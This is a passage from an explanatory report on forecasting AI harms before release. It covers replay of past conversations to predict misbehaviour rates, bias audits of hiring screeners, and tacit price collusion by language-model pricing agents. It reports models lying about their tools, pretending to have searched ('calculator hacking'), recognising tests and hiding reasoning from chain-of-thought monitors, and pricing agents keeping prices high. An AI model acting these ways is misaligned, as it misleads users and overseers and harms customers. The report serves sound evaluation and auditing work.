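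One of those simpler methods is OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the disallowed-content categories it covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent) and the usual test in seven (54 percent). Three of the usual test's six misses were in the extremism category, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's advantage was also smaller over all 27 comparisons, which include smaller changes. It was right in 20 and the usual test in 16. This second comparison is closer to a developer's position, because a developer cannot know before release which rates are about to change a lot.

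The other simple method, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the last release, was harder to beat. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on the average score that the team had registered as its main test (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

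| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation anticipated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that extrapolating from last year's rate could not have predicted. It also forecast a large fall in fabricated facts, but the rate rose. Its worst error, the 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier, was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

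Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will score highly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

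OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and notes that the technique cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviours, developers still need red-teaming or the rare-event methods described above. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the excess.

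The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. It is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, and it was fairly common, so catching it is weak evidence that the audit would find something subtler. For GPT-5.4, the team reported no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about three per 100,000 replies. That figure depends on the audit catching every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

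### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations now matched those in real use, so any systematic difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. They then isolated the effect of the change in conversations by comparing this result with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations.

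The replay caused most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT used in production, and has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer has more control over its software than over its users. But the finding covers the step from one version of GPT-5 to another, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

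OpenAI has since used the technique on real releases. For its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models, so that faults common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from about 0.03 to 0.02 percent. The median error from the replay fell to a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous release, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. A developer that keeps improving its method can easily end up with few forecasts that anyone has checked against real results.

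Software agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files, send messages and run programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of how the real tools had responded. A third model then tried to tell the imitation from the original. It mistook the imitation for the real tools 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had neither the code nor the records, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had both, which is about what guessing would produce.

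### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is in a test. This would bias the measured rate, however many test cases were used. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests.

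The researchers also examined the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before it answers. GPT-5.2 said it was being evaluated in between 1.2 and 26.8 percent of cases in alignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018 percent of cases in real use. On each of the study's three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Evidence from a newer model is less reassuring. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records. The original records came from a mixture of models, so part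 of their difference from Astra's rate may be due to the model rather than the simulation. When OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

That check depends on the model writing down its suspicions. The same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. In separate tests for the card, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of cases, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Replay removes the obvious cues, but it is unclear whether it will keep working as models get better at spotting the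 subtle ones.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot normally replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50 percent.

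In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, though no model had behaved that way in the original chats. The average error was about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools as for the others, though a few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user.

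Sheahan and Carroll both worked on the original study, so this is a replication with different data by the same team. They also applied the method to other companies' models, but could not check those forecasts because real rates were available only for OpenAI's models.

### What a label on one reply leaves out

These methods all estimate the same kind of quantity. A grader reads a reply, with the conversation that led to it, and marks it as a failure or not. The forecast is an average of those marks, or an estimate of how high the chance of a failure can go. OpenAI suggests that replay could be used to simulate "any deployment-time model property", which seems right for properties that a grader can recognise in one reply. None of these papers estimates a gap between groups, a reaction among rival systems or a change in a person over months. How far the methods could be extended to cover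 these has to be inferred from how they work.

A gap between groups looks the easiest to add. A grader who checked the hiring screener's rejections one at a time would mark none of them as failures, so the forecast would be zero however large the gap. The developer would have to record each decision instead of a verdict on it, along with the applicant's group and qualifications, and then compare the groups' rejection rates. Replay suits this well because the old and new screeners can judge the same past applications, and an error that shifts both groups' rates equally would not change the difference between them.

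The obstacle is the data, because OpenAI removes identifying information before it replays conversations, and this probably removes much of what would reveal an applicant's group. The study also left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, where most automated hiring presumably happens. An employer or its supplier would be better placed to run the replay. Extreme-value forecasts would not help, because they use only the ten highest scores, and a gap in ordinary decisions is a difference between averages.

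Replay has a deeper problem in a market of rival systems, because the rivals' recorded actions can't change in response to the new system. For example, a developer might test a new pricing agent on last year's records, in which both sellers charged the low price every day. Each day the agent sees the record so far and proposes the high price, but the next day's record still shows the rival responding to the old agent. The replay can't show whether the rival would have raised its price too, leaving customers paying more from then on, or kept its price low and taken the new agent's customers until the agent gave up.

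To tell them apart, the developer would have to run the new agent for many periods against other pricing programs that can respond to it, and estimate what independent sellers would have charged under the same conditions. The result would hold for the simulated rivals, but the developer would still need some reason to think that real rivals behave similarly, which more records of the old market would not provide.

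Something similar happens when a person uses a chatbot for months. The messages in a replayed conversation come from someone talking to the old model, and the replay stops after one new reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail to capture how a user and a model adapt to each other. In their preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates were rates of misbehaviour in single replies, so the finding has little bearing on whether users change.

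The emotional reliance category covers replies that encourage harmful dependency. Even a perfect forecast would have given OpenAI only the number of such replies to expect, not the number of people who would become dependent. Some people may ignore the encouragement, and others may come to rely on a chatbot that never offers any.

Angell and colleagues sketch how their method could extend to longer conversations, with a simulated user responding to each answer. Each conversation's weight would be the product of the weights of its replies. If the steered model is twice as likely as the original to write each of 20 replies, the conversation's weight is less than one millionth. Since the weights would vary enormously, a few conversations could dominate the estimate. The greater difficulty is that, to forecast whether people will become more isolated or more credulous, the simulated user would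 have to change as real people do, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

The missing information would have to come from long-term studies of real people, which are needed to detect any cumulative harm. Those studies could also help developers build a realistic simulated user. Until such studies are done, developers have some evidence that the trend stays linear when they extend a forecast from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand, but no such evidence for projecting a change in one person from weeks to years.

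## Disparate impact in hiring systems

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in hiring. *Disparate treatment* means that an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it. In a 1977 case cited by the law firm Benesch, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a prison's minimum height and weight for staff because of their effect on women. The disparate impact doctrine dates from the Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into statute, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

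If a hiring screener deducts points for being a woman, that is disparate treatment, and a reviewer may recognise it from one applicant's score. A screener that deducts points for career breaks can produce a disparate impact when more of the women than the men have had one, and this harm shows only in aggregate.

### The four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine the rule with a two-proportion z-test, so that a gap counts only if it is both large and unlikely to be due to chance:

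$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. A $z$ of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5 percent level.

The screener that rejected 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another had selection rates of 40% and 50%. Its impact ratio is 0.80, so it just passes the four-fifths rule, and the difference in rates is not statistically significant ($z = 1.42$). With the same rates among 400 applicants from each group, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the difference would be significant ($z = 2.84$).

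The two conditions make up for each other's weaknesses. An employer who hires one of five women and two of five men has a ratio of 0.5, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. An employer who selects 49 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, has a highly statistically significant gap, but the ratio is 0.98.

The ratio can also hide a large difference when most applicants pass. If a screener rejects 10 percent of Black applicants and 2 percent of white applicants, it selects 90 and 98 percent, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.92. The screener meets the four-fifths rule, although it rejects Black applicants at five times the rate of white applicants. Watkins, McKenna and Chen note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that counting rejections instead of selections generally gives a different ratio.

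Their main objection is that the rule is not the legal test. Regulators with limited resources use it out of court, but courts give more weight to significance tests, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Plaintiffs must first choose a relevant population. For example, women who challenge the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn might compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. Plaintiffs must also show that the employer's practice caused the gap.

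The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. In some settings, such as lending, regulators may also ask whether a less discriminatory model would have served the business adequately. A developer therefore cannot determine whether a screener is lawful just from a reported ratio of 0.81 or 0.79.

### Changing only the name

A gap in selection rates does not show what caused it. To find out whether a screener responds to race itself, researchers can give it pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Economists developed this *paired-résumé test* for human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

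Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the method on fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager, read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone screen.

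A pair that gets the same answer twice provides no evidence that the model favours either name. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the pairs in which the two answers differ:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the white name got a "yes", and $c$ is the number in which only the candidate with the Black name did. If race made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would be about equal. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

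For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives a $\chi^2$ of about 186. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. For two of those nine, the gap is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing fourteen models.

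The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment efforts caused the reversal. They did not test this explanation, and their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, but changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. These figures imply that it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the white name in about 1,460, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes may reflect the model's response to particular names rather than to race.

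The résumés in each pair differ only in the name, so a significant gap in results must come from the names. This makes the paired-résumé test good at detecting one form of disparate treatment. It reveals little about disparate impact, because it removes the differences between real groups of applicants. A screener that penalises career breaks will penalise both résumés in a pair equally, even if many more women than men have taken such breaks. The test also doesn't cover how the employer uses the screener's output.

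Even the effect of a candidate's identity on a model's output depends on what researchers vary and measure. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the name, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

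A model might therefore favour women when choosing whom to call and men when estimating pay, though the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Part of the salary gap came from the descriptive words. Where Keita and colleagues detected an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap.

The surrounding prompt also affects bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A test without such context may therefore miss a gap that appears in an employer's own software.

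A screener can also pass the name test without judging qualifications well, for example by approving every candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96 percent of the time, but many models did so less than 95 percent of the time. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably call it a tie.

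### Pooled rates and individual jobs

To measure disparate impact, researchers need decisions about real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained them from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database did. The models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and turned down 41.8 percent of applications, which employers were unlikely to consider further.

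Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white applicants and 52.5 percent from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from pooled data. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues explain why with an analogy. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled rates for men and women could still be equal.

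They therefore repeated the analysis for each position with enough applicants to test, 772 positions for Black applicants. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
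| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, although these were only a tenth of the positions tested. The 11,513 missing recommendations come from 39,986 applications, so at these positions the models recommended Black applicants at a rate about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. The pooled gap between white and Black applicants is 5.8 points. (The larger figure probably exaggerates the true gap somewhat, because positions where chance widened the gap were more likely to meet the test for adverse impact.)

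The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to remove bias from each model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why gaps appeared anyway. One possibility is that the people whose data pymetrics used to check a model differed from those who later applied for the job.

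The count of affected positions is probably too low. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and the average position received only about 90 applications from people who said they were Black, so all but large gaps are hard to detect. Without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises to 17.6 percent, though more of those would be false alarms. The gaps also do not establish that any employer broke the law. The study did not measure whether success at the games predicts success at work, which would matter to a defence of business necessity.

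### Rejection by every employer

Most job seekers apply to more than one employer. Suppose ten employers each reject 40 percent of applicants at random and independently. The chance that all ten reject a given person who applies to all of them is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01 percent. If all ten use one algorithm with the same pass mark, that chance is 40 percent. Each employer rejects 40 percent of its applicants in both cases, so an audit of a single employer would not detect the difference. To detect it, an auditor has to follow the same people across employers.

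Bommasani and colleagues could do this because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them. The researchers calculated how often this would happen if each position kept its rejection rate but rejections were statistically independent across positions. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position than this baseline predicted. If ten positions each rejected half of their applicants independently, about 0.1 percent of people who applied to all ten would be rejected from all of them.

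This is partly because an applicant to several positions was in effect taking one test. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Forty-two models also served more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model could receive the same score twice.

But weak candidates would often be rejected everywhere even if the employers had no vendor in common. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by analysing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of candidates whom every company rejected closely matched the share expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experiment's designers had made the fictitious candidates equally appealing. Real candidates differ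 in quality, and that alone would make employers' decisions agree more often. It is therefore unclear how much of the 4 percent is due to the shared vendor.

The researchers also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and each applicant passed at least 52. They then considered only models for jobs that shared applicants with the jobs each person had applied for. Applicants would have needed to apply to 25 of these positions to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

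### Looking for bias in one decision

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that looks for discrimination in one decision at a time, without comparing groups. It replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and any close proxies for them, with those of the advantaged group, then has the screener score the application again. If the decision changes, the tool flags it. In one example, an applicant's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, which turns a rejection into an acceptance.

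Barach's own results suggest that this method can't find all the decisions behind a disparity, so some of the disparity still shows only in aggregate. In the main experiment, Barach trained a model on American census data to predict who had a high income, and treated a positive prediction as a successful job application. The model's inputs included each person's sex, race and whether they were over 40, and its impact ratio for women was 0.078. Reversing every flagged decision raised that ratio to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. Both are still far below 0.8 because education and working hours, which Barach counts as merit, are correlated with sex and race.

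The method therefore detects disparate treatment, broadly defined to include the use of close proxies, and makes it recognisable in a single case even when nothing in the original file looks wrong. After the corrections, the tool flags no more decisions, and the disparity that remains is disparate impact. An auditor could reclassify education as a proxy, and the tool would then flag more decisions. But rescoring cannot determine whether an employer may legitimately reward education, which is a question of business necessity.

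The tool could still make human review more efficient. Barach counts an applicant as harmed if the screener would have accepted the same person with the advantaged group's characteristics. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest changes in score uncovered 55 percent of harmed applicants, while choosing cases by group membership uncovered 6 percent. These figures use the tool's own definition of harm, so they do not show that it finds decisions that are unfair by an independent standard.

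### Audits, lawsuits and enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144 requires automated hiring tools to undergo an annual independent audit that reports selection rates and impact ratios. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Bommasani and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the law. Employers have discretion over whether it applies to them, and official guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor pooled data from several employers. An audit of pymetrics using pooled data could report the reassuring impact ratio of 0.90 and miss the positions with adverse impact. Mills also reports that, since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

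The main court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. In May 2025, a federal court gave applicants aged 40 or over preliminary permission to sue together. It held that using Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" could count as a unified policy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. More than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs also want to bring race, sex and disability discrimination claims on behalf of much larger groups. The judge has allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

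On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the larger groups. Its arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, show how hard it is to prove from outside a harm that shows up only in aggregate. Workday contends there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that employers switch on and configure the features differently. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

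Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. That is weak evidence by itself, since most applicants to any job hear nothing or get rejected. A useful comparison would need each age group's rejection rate at both kinds of employer. The court has not ruled on these arguments and has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

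Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases lower priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending charges that rested only on unintentional discrimination, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes.

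The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw disparate impact guidelines, including the source of the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the planned effective date. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted on December 8, 2026, to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The companies' reports covered employees rather than applicants, but the agency had used them to look for signs of discrimination.

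Disparate impact remains unlawful under the federal statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. But Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, observes that private lawyers have been reluctant to bring large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying victims. They will now have to collect and analyse the data, and pay for that work, without the EEOC's help.

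### What a supplier can promise before release

A supplier can best support a promise about the effect of changing an applicant's name. With 24,024 pairs, the 95 percent interval around GPT-3.5-turbo's gap extended only 0.3 points in either direction. If a new screener had a gap near zero and an equally narrow interval, its supplier could promise that changing a name from white to Black would shift the average callback rate by less than half a point. The promise would apply only to the model version, prompt and kinds of job tested, and it would not cover the gap between real groups of applicants.

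The supplier can make a conditional promise about that gap by replaying last year's applications, if it knows the applicants' groups and has enough people from each. It also has to fix the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average a fifth of a standard deviation below the other's. If the employer accepts the top half of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it accepts only the top tenth of that group, the ratio falls to 0.69, even with the same screener and applicants.

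Employers use scores in different ways. Some pymetrics clients divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted all applicants into five tiers. A vendor should therefore state the job, the pass mark and the applicant pool that its promise assumes. A vendor with a thousand positions would have to test each one, and could promise very little about those with few applicants from some group.

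A vendor with records from many employers could also make a promise about how many applicants would be rejected from every job they apply for. Before releasing a new model, it could run all its models on past applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues did, and count the people who would not be recommended for any job in a realistic set. An individual employer can't do this because it sees only its own decisions. The vendor's promise couldn't cover jobs screened by other companies' software unless those companies shared their decisions about the same people.

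## Collusion among pricing systems

Whether customers overpay can depend on how several sellers' pricing programs respond to one another. A vendor of pricing software therefore learns less from testing its program before release than a vendor of hiring software, which can learn a good deal by testing on past applicants.

Suppose two kiosks sell bottled water that costs them nothing. At equal prices, each sells 10 bottles an hour. If one is cheaper, it takes five sales an hour from the other for every dollar of difference. No customer will pay more than $3. When each kiosk charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both settle at $2 and earn $20 an hour. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and $2 is the *competitive price*. A company that owned both kiosks would charge $3 and earn $30 an hour from each, so $3 is the *monopoly price*.

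Two independent kiosks can also end up at $3. If one cuts its price to $2.50, it sells 12.5 bottles an hour and earns $31.25, a gain of $1.25. But if the other responds by charging $2 from then on, the first can earn no more than $20. In *tacit collusion*, sellers that have never discussed prices keep them high because each expects its rivals to respond to a cut by lowering theirs.

Whether this works depends on patience and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers who return to the competitive price for good once a cut comes to light. A seller sticks to the high price if the weight it gives to the next period's profit, relative to this period's, is at least

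$$\frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}$$

where $D$ is the profit from undercutting, $C$ the profit from colluding, $N$ the competitive profit and $\rho$ the chance that the rival detects the cut. For the kiosks, certain detection gives 1.25/11.25, or 0.11, so even a fairly impatient seller would hold its price. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the threshold rises to 0.56.

Researchers usually measure the result with a *profit-gain index*:

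$$\frac{\text{observed profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

If both kiosks charge $2.70, each earns $27, and the index is (27 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.7. An index of 0 normally means competition and 1 means monopoly profit. But sellers that charge more than the monopoly price lose customers and profit, so a low index can also mean that customers pay even more than a monopolist would charge.

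### From learning algorithms to language models

The worry that pricing software could collude predates language models. In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues simulated markets in which each seller used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut for several periods and then return to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to.

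Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it. Some researchers also argued that the high prices came from programs that had not explored enough alternatives, rather than from a strategy.

Language models remove the first of these obstacles because they come already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent received the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, as well as notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation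 or price wars.

With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version pointing out that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit-gain index of about 0.55, calculated from the published profits. The version repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's.

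The second version gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either version whether undercutting would increase sales, the answer was yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, had almost no effect on prices.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore explains some of the behaviour, but the effect is small, around 4 percent of a monopolist's markup. The agents' responses to each other were also mild, far weaker than the kiosk's permanent return to $2. Under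 the wording that produced the highest prices, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's price in the next period was about one cent lower.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the wording that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the index about 0.43. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that wording affected prices in the same direction, but at a lower level. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with one version and 29 percent with the other, and few reached the monopoly level. The size of the wording effect in one model is a poor guide to prices in another.

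### Sellers that differ

Real sellers differ in their aims and their data. Keppo and colleagues tested both differences, using an open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in a market with the same competitive and monopoly prices. They told patient agents to value the next period's profit at 95 percent of the current one's, and short-sighted agents to ignore future profit. In another condition, one agent could not see its rival's past prices. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, five times per condition.

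| Two sellers | Average price, DeepSeek model | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (22% above competitive) | 2.31 (57% above) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (10% above) | 2.00 (36% above) |
| One without its rival's prices | 1.58 (7% above) | 2.09 (42% above) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (no difference) | 1.05 (29% below) |

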